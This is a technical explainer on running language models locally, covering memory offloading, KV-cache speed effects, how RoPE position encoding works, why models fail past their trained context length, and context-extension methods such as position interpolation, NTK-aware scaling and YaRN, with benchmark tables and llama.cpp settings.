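If the weights and cache don't fit in the graphics card's memory, some of them must go into system memory. llama.cpp can assign whole layers or parts of layers to the main processor. In mixture-of-experts models, it moves expert weights first, because each token uses only a few of the experts but all of the other weights. Users can also leave the weights on the card and keep the cache in system memory with `--no-kv-offload`, where "offload" means moving work to the graphics card. In Ollama, an entry such as "48%/52% CPU/GPU" in `ollama ps` shows that the model is split.

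Keeping a sixth of the data outside the card can nearly halve the speed. With 32,768 tokens in a 16-bit cache, Qwen3 14B needs 13.4 GB, about 2.2 GB more than the 12 GB card can hold. If the processors can read 500 GB per second from the card and 80 GB per second from system memory, and must read everything once per token, the 11.2 GB on the card take 22 milliseconds and the other 2.2 GB take 27. The model would then generate about 20 tokens per second, compared with 37 if everything were on a large enough card.

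That calculation assumes that the program has planned the split and that each processor works on the data in its own memory. If a program instead allocates too much graphics memory, Windows automatically moves the excess to system memory, and the graphics card has to fetch it over a slower connection. The Stack Sentinel found that generation then "crawls", and stopped such tests without recording a speed.

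### Reserving memory and filling it

A large allocated context takes up memory but hardly affects speed as long as everything fits on the card. InventiveHQ, an IT consultancy, tested this in *The Context-Length Tax* with Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on a 16 GB card. It restarted llama.cpp's server at each of five context lengths and sent it the same short prompts. The model wrote 80.2 tokens per second with 2K tokens allocated and 80.3 with 32K. The wait for a prompt of about 200 tokens rose only from 86 to 89 milliseconds.

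Memory use rose by 1,710 MiB as soon as the server had loaded, close to the 1,680 MiB that the formula predicts for a model that has 28 layers with 4 KV heads of dimension 128. The measurements between the shortest and longest settings were less regular. On an Apple M3 Max, the testers also found no loss of speed with a longer context setting.

Filling the cache does slow the model down. The Stack Sentinel measured the speed of writing 128 tokens with different amounts of text already in a 16-bit cache:

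| Tokens in the cache | Qwen3 1.7B: speed | Qwen3 1.7B: time per token | Gemma 4 12B: speed | Gemma 4 12B: time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 293 tokens/s | 3.4 ms | 56.9 tokens/s | 17.6 ms |
| 4,096 | 226 tokens/s | 4.4 ms | 53.6 tokens/s | 18.7 ms |
| 16,384 | 133 tokens/s | 7.5 ms | 52.4 tokens/s | 19.1 ms |
| 32,768 | 87 tokens/s | 11.5 ms | 50.8 tokens/s | 19.7 ms |

For Qwen3 1.7B, the time per token rises in nearly a straight line, by about a quarter of a millisecond for every 1,000 tokens in the cache. Those 1,000 tokens take up about 115 MB, so the card reads the cache at roughly 470 GB per second, close to its rated memory bandwidth of 504 GB per second. Decode time therefore grows linearly because each new token requires one more reading of the whole cache:

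time per token ≈ (weights + cache per token × tokens in the cache) / memory bandwidth

This predicts that at 16,384 tokens, Qwen3 1.7B will be 59 percent slower than with an empty context, and Qwen3 14B will be 23 percent slower. The measured slowdowns were slightly smaller, at 55 and 21 percent, probably because some of the time goes into work other than reading memory. Most of Gemma 4 12B's small slowdown came with the first 4,096 tokens, which fill its sliding windows. After that, only eight layers have more to read.

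A smaller cache reduces this slowdown. With 32,768 tokens in the context, Qwen3 1.7B wrote 123 tokens per second when the cache used 8 bits per number, compared with 87 when it used 16. With an empty context, the 8-bit cache was slightly slower, at 277 tokens per second instead of 293.

Prefill grows faster than linearly because every token in the prompt has its own query. With full attention, the first token compares its query with one key, the second with two, and the last of n tokens with n. The total is

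1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

which is about half of n².

Outside the attention calculation, Qwen3 14B does about 30 billion operations per token, two for each parameter, regardless of prompt length. In attention, comparing a query with a key takes 256 operations per head, and adding the weighted value takes another 256. With 40 query heads in each of 40 layers, this comes to 819,200 operations for each pair of tokens. The total attention work therefore equals the rest only when the prompt reaches about 70,000 tokens.

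| Prompt length | Attention per token, on average | Total work relative to 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1.7 billion operations | 1 |
| 32,768 | 13 billion operations | 11 |
| 131,072 | 54 billion operations | 85 |

The longest prompt in the table has 32 times as many tokens as the shortest and needs about 85 times as much computation. The waiting time also depends on how efficiently the software performs each part. In a continuing chat, the server can keep the cache of the earlier messages, so the user waits only while it processes the new ones. Truncation changes the beginning of the prompt, so the server may have to process much of the prompt again.

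### The position encoding stays the same

Setting a longer context length does not prepare the model for longer texts. llama.cpp has separate options for the number of tokens, the base speed of the RoPE rotations and the scaling of these rotations, and it uses the model file's value for any option the user leaves unset. Raising the allocated context from 4,096 to 32,768 changes only the number of tokens. The hundredth token of a prompt gets the same rotation as before, and the model's weights stay the same.

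If the user sets a context length longer than the one listed in the model file, llama.cpp logs a warning about a "possible training context overflow". It applies any RoPE scaling that the model file specifies, but doesn't otherwise turn scaling on automatically. The underlying library doesn't enforce the listed length, so whether a conversation can run past it depends on the program using the library. The server in build 7965 limits each slot to the listed length.

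Microsoft's Phi-3 models with a 128K context are an exception. They come with one set of rotation factors for short contexts and another for long ones. Since the change *llama : add phi3 128K model support*, llama.cpp has chosen between them based on the allocated context, not the prompt length. Raising the setting past the original context length can therefore change the answer even to a short question.

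## Why does a model fail beyond the length it was trained on?

Local software encodes the position of token 50,000 with the same formula it uses for token 100. The formula has no upper limit, so the program runs without an error. But if a model was trained on 4,096 tokens at a time, its training did not include some of the values the formula produces at position 50,000, and its accuracy can drop to zero past the trained length.

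### How RoPE encodes position

Without a position encoding, the dot product of a query and a key in the first layer doesn't depend on where the two tokens are in the text. The query for "mice" and the key for "cats" would produce the same score in "cats chase mice" as in "chase cats mice". Most open-weight models add position information with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Su and colleagues introduced in 2021.

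RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers. A head dimension of 128 gives 64 pairs, numbered from i = 0 to i = 63. You can picture each pair as an arrow in a plane. RoPE turns the arrow by the angle

position × b^(−2i/d)

in radians, where d is the head dimension and b, the base, is a fixed number, originally 10,000. The first pair turns by one radian, about 57 degrees, per token. Each later pair turns more slowly than the one before it. RoPE leaves the values unrotated.

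Although the rotations depend on absolute positions, the attention score depends only on the distance between the two tokens. To see why, take a single pair and write θ for its speed, b^(−2i/d). Before the rotation, the query's arrow has length |q| and direction α, and the key's arrow has length |k| and direction β. If the query is at position m and the key at position n, RoPE changes the directions to α + mθ and β + nθ. The dot product of two arrows equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, so this pair adds

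|q| |k| cos((α + mθ) − (β + nθ)) = |q| |k| cos(α − β + (m − n)θ)

to the score. The positions now appear only as the difference m − n. The same is true of every pair, and the full score is the sum over all pairs, divided by √d.

For example, suppose θ is 0.01 and both arrows have length 1 and the same original direction. With the query at position 300 and the key at position 200, the pair adds cos(1) = 0.54, and it adds the same amount at positions 10,300 and 10,200. Rotations also add up, so llama.cpp's context shift can reuse cached keys. If a key moves back 2,047 positions, turning it back by that many positions gives exactly the rotation for its new position.

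### Angles that never occur in training

A pair completes a full turn every 2π/θ = 2π × b^(2i/d) tokens. The table shows this period for two Meta models with a head dimension of 128. Llama 2 has a base of 10,000 and a trained length of 4,096 tokens. Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of Llama 3.1 8B, has a base of 500,000 and a trained length of 8,192 tokens.

| Pair | Llama 2: tokens per turn | Llama 2: turns within trained length | Llama 3 8B: tokens per turn | Llama 3 8B: turns within trained length |
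|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 652 | 6.3 | 1,304 |
| 16 | 63 | 65 | 167 | 49 |
| 32 | 628 | 6.5 | 4,443 | 1.8 |
| 45 | 4,080 | 1.0 | 63,866 | 0.13 |
| 46 | 4,712 | 0.87 | 78,400 | 0.10 |
| 63 | 54,410 | 0.08 | 2,559,000 | 0.003 |

In Llama 2, 18 of the 64 pairs never complete a turn in training, as Liu, Yan and colleagues calculated in *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation* (2023). Pair 45 is the last one that does, and it barely completes its turn.

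The slowest pair covers only 27 degrees within 4,096 tokens. If the query's and key's arrows originally point the same way, this pair adds between 89 and 100 percent of |q| |k| to the score at every distance in training. At a distance of 8,192 tokens it adds 58 percent, and at 20,000 it subtracts 67 percent. *Beyond Real* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) points to this change of sign. For slow pairs, the sines and cosines are never negative within the trained length, but they become negative on longer inputs.

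Training adjusts the matrices that produce queries and keys so that the scores work well at the distances found in the training texts. It does not determine the scores at other distances. The fast-rotating pairs have already passed through every angle many times during training, so a longer text adds no new angles for them.

In one experiment, a single pair caused most of the failure. In *LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), models learned the rotation speeds during training on 2,048-token sequences. In the largest model, with 2.5 billion parameters, one pair came to dominate, with a full turn every 4,170 tokens. It lowered the scores of distant tokens. But half a turn takes about 2,085 tokens, so just beyond the trained length the pair began to raise them instead. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, then rose sharply. (A perplexity of 10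 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.) Slowing this one pair on longer texts was enough to prevent the sharp rise. In models with ordinary RoPE, several pairs share the positional effect, so the failure is harder to trace to one of them.

A larger base slows down every pair except the first. Over 32,768 tokens with a base of 500,000, the fastest pair makes more than 5,215 turns and the slowest about a hundredth of a turn, according to Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*. Such a slow pair is almost harmless on a longer text. In Llama 3 8B, it moves from 1.2 to 2.3 degrees when the length doubles from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens. However, the larger base leaves 29 pairs that don't complete a turn within 8,192 tokens, and some of them move a long way when the text gets longer. Pair 40, for example, goes from 129 to 257 degrees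 over the same doubling. A large base is useful when developers also train the model on longer texts, but it doesn't make new angles safe by itself.

### Why nearby text is affected too

*Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reports that a model trained on 2,048 tokens fails beyond that length even when the text it needs is close by. For example, if a question is at position 3,000 and the answer is at position 2,900, the model fails even though they are only 100 tokens apart, a distance that was common in training.

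This can happen because the softmax divides a fixed total weight among all the keys, including those at distances not seen in training. Suppose the answer's key has a score of 10, and one faraway key has a score of 20 because of an unfamiliar angle. The faraway key gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as much weight, so the answer's value contributes almost nothing to the result. That result then affects the token's query, key and value in the next layer.

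Chen and colleagues showed that such scores are possible by fitting a function of the same form as RoPE's score to random points. The fitted function stayed roughly between −1 and 1 up to a distance of 2,048 but exceeded 8,000 beyond it. This is a mathematical illustration, so it doesn't show how large the scores become in a trained model.

Measurements on Llama 2 connect the failure to the slow pairs. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the model with different bases and measured how much each group of numbers contributed to the attention scores. The first 92 numbers in each query and key, which belong to pairs that completed a turn in the original training, contributed fairly steadily at all distances. The last 36 numbers' contribution varied much more.

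Researchers also tried smaller bases, which make the slow pairs rotate faster. With a trained length of 4,096, the slowest pair covers about a quarter turn at a base of 2,608, a half turn at 1,304 and a full turn at 652. If unseen angles caused the failure, accuracy on long texts would improve more quickly around these values, and it did. At a base of 500, every pair completed a turn in training, and perplexity rose gradually on longer texts instead of jumping at a certain length.

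Another way to avoid new angles is to repeat a fixed set of angles however long the text gets. *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (2026) describes models that do this. They were trained on sequences of only 768 tokens, but their perplexity stayed nearly flat up to 16K tokens.

### Open models past their trained length

The early Llama models failed abruptly beyond their trained length. On a collection of books, Chen and colleagues measured a perplexity of 7.20 for Llama 1 7B at its trained length of 2,048 tokens, and above 1,000 at 4,096 tokens, which is comparable to that of an untrained model.

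Newer models don't all behave this way. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jet-Long*, ran several open models past their trained length without changing the position encoding. These are their average scores, in percent, on the 13 RULER tasks:

| Model | Trained length | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 96K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8K | 91.5 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 32K | 77.6 | 70.3 | 63.9 | 42.9 | 13.2 | 2.4 |
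| Qwen3 8B | 32K | 78.8 | 81.2 | 77.6 | 61.2 | 19.7 | 3.0 |

Llama 3 8B's score fell to zero at twice its trained length. Qwen3 8B kept almost four fifths of its 32K score at 64K, but hardly any of it at four times its trained length. A later Qwen3 30B-A3B model, which supports 256K tokens without scaling, declined even more slowly, scoring 74.7 at 256K, 67.2 at 512K and 26.8 at one million tokens.

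These models differ in base, training data and trained length, so the comparison can't show why some work at longer contexts than others. Counting completed turns isn't enough to predict the length at which a model will fail. Liu and colleagues used such a count to estimate the longest context a model can handle after fine-tuning with a larger base, but the review *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) cautions against treating their formula as a hard limit for every model.

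The Qwen3 results suggest that slightly exceeding the trained length does little harm. The context length in the file for the original Qwen3 30B-A3B, for example, is only 8,192 tokens above the trained length. If that model behaves like Qwen3 8B, the extra tokens probably reduce accuracy only slightly.

### Causes other than unseen angles

If unfamiliar angles were the only problem, a model that never encounters them should work at any length. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) tested this by training small models with different position encodings or types of attention. Each had 345 million parameters and was trained on about 30 billion tokens, in sequences of 8,192. The researchers turned 5 percent of the training samples into RULER-style tasks, so the models were trained on the kind of question used to test them.

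The test had three tasks, with 100 examples of each at every length. In the first, the model had to find a single hidden item. In the multi-key task, it had to find the right item among similar ones with different keys. Variable tracking required it to follow a chain of assignments through the text. An answer counted only if the model predicted every token of it correctly. The table gives the scores for the three tasks in that order, in percent:

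| Attention | Position encoding | 8K | 16K | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | RoPE | 100 / 99 / 42 | all 0 | all 0 | all 0 |
| Full | HoPE | 100 / 99 / 54 | 99 / 92 / 16 | 75 / 4 / 5 | all 0 |
| HiLS (sparse) | RoPE | 100 / 65 / 53 | all 0 | all 0 | all 0 |
| HiLS (sparse) | None | 99 / 91 / 77 | 92 / 66 / 43 | 44 / 16 / 6 | 3 / 0 / 0 |
| HiLS (sparse) | HoPE | 100 / 91 / 73 | 100 / 85 / 65 | 100 / 89 / 67 | 100 / 88 / 69 |
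| NSA (sparse) | HoPE | 89 / 58 / 33 | 61 / 24 / 3 | 25 / 10 / 5 | 9 / 2 / 0 |

Both RoPE models scored zero on every test at 16K, the first length tested beyond the trained one. When the researchers applied the scaling method YaRN to the full-attention model, without further training, its scores at 16K rose to 99, 93 and 21. The existing weights could therefore still achieve two high scores out of three once the angles were closer to those seen in training. But YaRN also sharpens attention, so the change in angles may not explain the whole recovery.

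HoPE keeps only the faster rotations. In this experiment, it stopped every pair that needs more than 4,096 tokens to complete a turn and left the rest unchanged. (With a base of 10,000 and a head dimension of 128, the stopped pairs would be the same 18 slow pairs as in Llama 2.) The remaining pairs each complete about two turns or more within 8,192 tokens, so a longer text contains no new angles. This helped a great deal at 16K. Yet the full-attention HoPE model's score on the multi-key task fell from 92 percent at 16K to 4 percent at 32K, which unseen angles can't explain.

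Models fail partly because more keys compete for attention in a longer text. Even if each irrelevant token gets only a tiny weight, thousands of them together can take most of the total. Hu and colleagues found that the full-attention HoPE model spread its weights as widely as if it had attended equally to about 85 tokens at 8K and about 1,200 at 64K. They then lengthened the query vectors slightly at positions past 8,192, which increases the differences between scores and concentrates the weights. The vectors were only 14 percent longer at position 32,768, but the multi-key score rose from 4 to 97 percent at 32K and from 0 to 48 percent at 128K. Variable tracking improved much less, from 5 to 18 percent at 32K.

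Sparse attention limits the competition differently, by keeping the number of competing tokens constant however long the text becomes. For each query, HiLS selects 32 chunks of 64 tokens and adds a window of the most recent 512 tokens. With HiLS and HoPE together, the model still scored 99, 91 and 52 percent at 512K tokens, 64 times the training length.

Selecting a fixed number of chunks helps only if the right ones are among them. NSA also selects a limited number of chunks and used the same position encoding, but it did poorly. In the single-item task at 64K, NSA ranked first a chunk containing the answer, in at least one layer, in 10 percent of cases, compared with 98 percent for HiLS.

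Leaving out the position encoding doesn't solve the problem either. The model can still learn a token's position, because the causal mask lets the first token attend to one key and the thousandth token to a thousand. Hu and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to read a token's position from the model's internal vectors. Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, the probes became more accurate within 8K, and the model's average score at that length rose from 82.3 to 88.7 percent, but its score at 128K fell from 42.0 to 1.0 percent. This suggests that the model had learned to rely on position patterns that hold only within the trained length.

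A model with RoPE can develop a similar dependence. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) examined the attention of a model trained to copy text. One of the patterns the model had learned located the next token to copy. Once the copying passed the trained length, this pattern developed gaps and eventually broke down.

The results come from small models on synthetic tasks, and larger models may respond differently. But the full-attention HoPE model shows that removing unseen angles doesn't guarantee good results at any length.

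### What the user sees

The first sign may be a fluent answer that is wrong. Tang and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B before chat training and measured a perplexity on books of 9.25 at 32K and 9.18 at 64K, so the model predicted text as well at twice its trained length as within it. At 64K, it scored between 79 and 100 percent on the three RULER tasks that ask for a single hidden item, but 41.6 and 12.4 percent on two harder multi-key tasks. When they mapped the distant positions back into the trained range, the same weights scored 92.2 and 70.8 percent on those two tasks. Because the answer would be well written in both cases, a user could easily miss that the model had overlooked the relevant passage or used the wrong one.

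At even longer contexts, the language itself deteriorates. The same model's perplexity was 19 at 96K and 79 at 128K. Sentences may not follow from one another, or the model may get stuck repeating a word or phrase. At perplexities above 1,000, as in Llama 1 at 4,096 tokens, the text is nonsense. Repetition can also come from sampling settings or a damaged model file, so it helps to try a short prompt before concluding that context length is the cause.

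The software partly determines which of these a user encounters. With llama.cpp's server, the limit on each conversation normally takes effect before the output turns to nonsense, but other programs may let the conversation continue past that point.

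## How is a model's context extended beyond its trained length, and at what cost?

Beyond the trained length, the slow RoPE pairs reach angles absent from training. One remedy is to make them turn more slowly, so that a longer text covers the same range of angles. The scale factor is s = L′/L, where L is the trained length and L′ is the new length. The example below extends Llama 2 (base 10,000, head dimension 128) from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, so s = 4.

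### Three ways to slow the rotations

Position interpolation, the simplest method, replaces position m with m/s. With s = 4, token 16,000 gets the rotation that token 4,000 had in training, and token 16,001 gets the rotation for position 4,000.25. No two tokens are then more than 4,096 positions apart. Chen and colleagues proved that attention scores at these fractional distances stay close to the scores at the neighbouring whole numbers. Their bound on the deviation is at least 600 times smaller than the bound for scores beyond the trained length.

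Interpolation slows every pair by the same factor, even the fastest pair, which passed through every angle in training and didn't need slowing. That pair normally turns by 57 degrees from one token to the next. After fourfold interpolation it turns by only 14 degrees, which makes it harder for the model to tell the order of neighbouring tokens.

NTK-aware scaling leaves positions alone and raises the base:

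b′ = b · s^(d/(d−2))

With d = 128 and s = 4, the base rises from 10,000 to about 40,900. The exponent is chosen so that the last pair, whose speed is b^(−(d−2)/d), turns s times more slowly, as in position interpolation, while the first pair keeps its speed. The first pair does so with any base, because b⁰ = 1. The pairs in between slow down by a factor of s^(2i/(d−2)). The method first appeared in 2023 in a post by the user bloc97 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models at home. Its name refers to neural tangent kernel theory, which suggests that networks have trouble learning fine detail when their inputs lack fast-changing components.

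With NTK-aware scaling, some pairs still reach angles that did not occur in training. Pair 50 of Llama 2 turns 176 degrees over 4,096 tokens. The scaling slows it to a third of that speed, but the text is four times as long, so the pair reaches 234 degrees.

YaRN treats the pairs according to how far they turned in training. For each pair, let r be the number of full turns within the trained length. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, recommend these rules for Llama models:

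- If r is above 32, keep the original speed θ.
- If r is below 1, use θ/s, as in position interpolation.
- In between, mix the two: the new speed is (1 − γ)·θ/s + γ·θ, with γ = (r − 1)/31.

In Llama 2, this leaves the 21 fastest pairs unchanged, slows the 18 slowest by the full factor, and slows the other 25 by smaller factors. The table shows how many times more slowly some of the pairs turn when s = 4.

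| Pair | Turns within 4,096 tokens | Position interpolation | NTK-aware scaling | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 652 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 65 | 4 | 1.42 | 1 |
| 32 | 6.5 | 4 | 2.02 | 2.61 |
| 50 | 0.49 | 4 | 3.00 | 4 |
| 63 | 0.08 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

YaRN also sharpens attention, because a longer text has more keys that compete for weight. It multiplies every query and every key by

0.1 · ln s + 1

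which is about 1.14 for s = 4. The scores are products of queries and keys, so they grow by 1.14², or about 30 percent. If one key's score was 2 points higher than another's, it used to get 7.4 times as much weight and now gets 13.4 times as much. Peng and colleagues found the formula by trying different values on the Llama 1 models and fitting a curve to the best ones. It worked fairly well on Llama 2 too, but nothing guarantees that it is the best choice for other models.

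The comparison applied each method to Llama 1 7B, which has a trained length of 2,048 tokens, without further training. The table gives the perplexity on ten long mathematical documents after a fourfold extension. Lower perplexity is better, and it normally falls as the model is given more text.

| Method | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 4.05 | – | – |
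| Position interpolation | 7.09 | 6.39 | 6.18 |
| NTK-aware scaling | 4.27 | 3.84 | above 10 |
| YaRN without sharpening | 4.39 | 4.03 | 4.11 |
| YaRN | 4.19 | 3.77 | 3.65 |

NTK-aware scaling works well up to 4,096 tokens but fails at 8,192, which is consistent with some angles still being new to the model. With the factor set to 8 instead of 4, its perplexity at 8,192 tokens is 4.24, so users have to choose a larger factor than the extension they want. YaRN's sharpening of attention accounts for much of its advantage at the full length.

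### Why further training usually follows

A model extended by interpolation without further training works, but poorly. When Chen and colleagues extended Llama 1 7B this way from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, its perplexity on books was 16.1, compared with 7.2 for the original model at 2,048. When they extended it to 16,384 tokens, its perplexity was 112. After 200 steps of training on long texts, perplexity fell to about 7.1 at both lengths, and after 1,000 steps it was below 7.

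Training on long texts without scaling worked much less well. Chen and colleagues measured how far back the model could find a five-digit passkey in repetitive filler text, counting a distance as reached if the model succeeded at least 20 percent of the time. After 10,000 steps of ordinary training on 8,192-token texts, the distance had grown only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens. With interpolation, it reached 32,768 tokens after 200 steps. Chen and colleagues suggest that training with interpolation is so quick because the model only has to adapt to the new positions rather than learn new facts.

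YaRN also needs little training. Peng and colleagues extended Llama 2 7B to 64K tokens with 400 steps on 64K-token pieces of books, about 1.7 billion tokens. This took 256 hours of computing on A100 data-centre cards. They then doubled the scale factor and trained for 200 more steps, still on 64K-token texts. The resulting model had a perplexity of 2.37 at 128K, slightly better than its 2.45 at 64K, and found the passkey in 99.4 percent of tests up to 128K. It could therefore use twice the length of its training texts, at least for a task as easy as finding a passkey.

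The extended models lose some accuracy on short texts. Chen and colleagues tested Llama 1 7B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Its score fell from 76.1 percent to 73.2 after extension to 8,192 tokens and to 64.7 after extension to 32,768. They suspect that BoolQ requires close attention to word order, which would fit the slowing of the fast pairs. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, the score fell by less than 2 points after the longer extension.

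YaRN reduces this loss but doesn't remove it. Peng and colleagues trained Llama 1 7B for 400 steps with each method, at a scale factor of 16. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the original model scored 35.7 percent. It scored 25.9 after position interpolation, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, and 30.0 after YaRN. YaRN without sharpening scored higher, at 32.7. For Llama 2 13B, the score fell from 55.8 to 51.9 with YaRN at a factor of 32.

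Many developers now raise the base and train on long texts before release, so users don't have to scale anything. Code Llama, a 2023 model from Meta, used a base of one million.

### Settings on a local machine

A model file's metadata normally includes its RoPE settings, and llama.cpp's command-line options can override them. Debian's manual page describes these options:

| Option | What it sets | If left unset |
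|---|---|---|
| `--rope-scaling` | The method: `none`, `linear` (position interpolation) or `yarn` | The file's method, otherwise `linear` |
| `--rope-scale` | The factor s | The file's value |
| `--rope-freq-base` | The base, for NTK-aware scaling | The file's value |
| `--yarn-orig-ctx` | The trained length from which YaRN counts turns | The context length in the file |
| `--yarn-beta-slow`, `--yarn-beta-fast` | The ends of YaRN's ramp, 1 and 32 turns in the Llama example | Automatic |

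Setting only `--rope-scale 4` on a model without scaling metadata therefore applies position interpolation, which had the highest perplexity at short lengths in the comparison above.

Qwen's model card for Qwen3 8B gives a context length of 32,768 tokens natively and 131,072 with YaRN. For llama.cpp, the Qwen team's instructions are to add these options:

`-c 131072 --rope-scaling yarn --rope-scale 4 --yarn-orig-ctx 32768`

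The first option sets the allocated context, and the other three set the position encoding. If only the first were set, the program would reserve the memory but use the original rotations, while setting only the other three would change the rotations without making room for more text.

The last option matters because the length in the file can differ from the trained length. For Qwen3 30B-A3B, llama.cpp reads 40,960 from the file, but the model was trained only up to 32,768. With Qwen3's base of one million, the wrong value would shift YaRN's ramp by only about one pair, so omitting the option probably does little harm here.

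The RoPE options may not be enough to extend the context in llama.cpp's server. Build 7965 limits each conversation to the context length listed in the model file, which these options don't change. The `--override-kv` option can replace that metadata entry for one run. A user who raises the listed length this way should also set `--yarn-orig-ctx` explicitly, because its default depends on the listed length.

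vLLM takes the same settings in a different form. For the much larger Qwen3.5 397B, an answer on vLLM's forum describes an extension from 262,144 to 1,010,000 tokens, again with YaRN and a factor of 4. The user passes the new RoPE values with `--hf-overrides` and sets an environment variable that permits lengths above the model's own limit.

Scaling doesn't change the size of each token's keys and values, so memory use rises only because the cache holds more tokens. With Qwen3 8B, the cache grows from 4.5 GiB at 32,768 tokens to 18 GiB at 131,072.

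### The price on shorter texts

The Qwen team warns that YaRN may reduce performance on shorter texts and advises users to switch it on only when they need long contexts. The common open-source programs use static YaRN, which applies the same factor to every text, so a 500-token question gets the rotations and sharpening meant for 131,072 tokens.

Tang and colleagues measured this on the chat-trained versions of Qwen3. They ran RULER on three generated datasets and averaged the scores. These are the results for Qwen3 8B, in percent:

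| Method | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 96K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 84.6 | 78.8 | 81.2 | 77.6 | 61.2 | 19.7 | 3.0 |
| YaRN | 84.8 | 81.0 | 74.2 | 76.2 | 64.9 | 61.5 | 56.9 |
| Dynamic NTK | 84.6 | 78.9 | 81.2 | 77.8 | 77.6 | 70.6 | 63.6 |
| Jet-Long | 84.5 | 78.8 | 81.2 | 77.5 | 74.9 | 72.9 | 68.9 |

YaRN raised the score a lot at 96K and 128K but by less than 4 points at 64K, and it lowered the score by 7 points at 16K. The drop was far larger for the smaller Qwen3 1.7B. With YaRN, its score fell from 81.5 to 72.1 at 4K, and at 16K it fell from 70.3 to 17.2, partly because the model often returned an empty answer. Even at 64K, twice the trained length, it scored higher without YaRN (42.9) than with it (27.3).

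A later Qwen3 30B-A3B model with a native length of 256K shows the same pattern. YaRN lowered its score from 74.7 to 62.2 at 256K and from 67.2 to 59.8 at 512K, but raised it from 26.8 to 57.7 at one million tokens. In these tests, YaRN was clearly worth using only well beyond twice the native length.

The size of the loss depends on the model and probably on the test conditions. In the Qwen team's own RULER test, Qwen3 14B scored 85.1 at 128K with YaRN, far above the 56.9 that Tang and colleagues found for the 8B model. Six billion more parameters may not explain such a gap.

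A smaller scaling factor raises perplexity less. In Peng and colleagues' test of Llama 1 7B, perplexity at 2,048 tokens was 4.05 without scaling. With YaRN, it was 4.07 at a factor of 2, 4.19 at 4, 4.37 at 8 and 4.61 at 16. A factor of 2 is enough for a 60,000-token document in Qwen3, so a factor of 4 would slow the rotations more than necessary.

### Why the scale usually stays fixed during a conversation

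Dynamic scaling avoids worse results on short texts by increasing the factor only when the text exceeds the trained length. It uses s = max(1, l/L), where l is the current length and L is the trained length. Up to L, s is 1 and scaling has no effect. Dynamic NTK in the table above applies this rule to NTK-aware scaling, and its scores up to 32K match those of the unscaled model.

The KV cache makes this harder. Runtimes commonly store keys after rotating them, so they don't have to rotate every old key again for each new token. Each stored key therefore includes the scale used when it was computed.

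Suppose a program using position interpolation switches from s = 1 to s = 4 during a conversation. The cached key for token 1,000 keeps its rotation for position 1,000, but a new query at token 1,100 gets the rotation for position 275. Their rotations therefore put the key 725 positions after the query, when it should be 25 positions before it. A key after the query never occurs in training because the causal mask hides later tokens.

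Peng and colleagues point out this problem and recommend storing the keys before rotation, so that the program can rotate them with the current scale. The program can instead correct the stored keys. In the example, turning the old key back by 750 positions gives it the rotation for position 250. With YaRN, each pair needs a different correction, and the key's length also has to change because the sharpening factor depends on s.

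llama.cpp avoids the problem by taking the RoPE settings as options at startup, so old and new keys share one scale. The same consideration may explain why it chooses between Phi-3's short and long rotation factors by the allocated context, which stays the same as the conversation grows.

Context shift doesn't change the scale, but if YaRN is on, llama.cpp has to use YaRN's slower speeds when it rotates the stored keys to their new positions. With a factor of 4, moving a key back by 2,047 tokens turns the slow pairs only as far as a move of about 512 tokens would without YaRN.

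Correcting the keys still leaves an approximation, because the keys and values in later layers come from attention results that the model computed with the old rotations. Removing this difference would require processing the whole text again. Tang and colleagues tested how much it matters in Jet-Long, their method that changes its scale as the text grows. On Qwen3 1.7B, they compared a corrected cache with full reprocessing just before and after a change of scale. The largest difference in the model's output scores rose from about 0.2 to 0.8, but the top-ranked next token was the same in every case they checked. Among RULER answers of similar length, those during which the scale changed scored 0.7 points lower on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

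Jet-Long keeps the original positions of the most recent 2,048 tokens. It divides the positions of earlier tokens by a whole number G and rounds down, so that G neighbouring tokens share a position. G is the smallest number that keeps the positions within the trained length. For Qwen3 8B, G is 1 for texts of up to 32,768 tokens, so the method changes nothing, and 4 for a text of 100,000 tokens. The cache keeps the original keys, and the program applies the adjusted positions while computing attention.

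The window of unchanged recent positions proved essential. When the researchers set it to zero, the RULER scores of Qwen3 4B and 8B at 64K and beyond fell below 5 percent. With any window from 512 to 4,096 tokens, scores stayed within 2 points of the best. The method is somewhat slower, reading prompts of 64K to 128K tokens on an NVIDIA H100 server card at 83 to 88 percent of the speed of a fast standard implementation. It also needs its own attention code, so a user can't switch it on with llama.cpp's RoPE options.

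### What scaling leaves to training

Scaling can bring the angles back into the trained range, but it doesn't change the weights, so it doesn't train the model to find and combine information across longer distances.

The small models of Hu and colleagues show how unevenly accuracy recovers. Their full-attention model with RoPE, trained on 8,192-token texts, scored zero on every task beyond that length. Dynamic YaRN gave these results without further training:

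| Task | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a single item | 100 | 99 | 92 | 74 | 44 |
| Finding the right item among similar ones | 99 | 93 | 84 | 58 | 39 |
| Following a chain of assignments | 42 | 21 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

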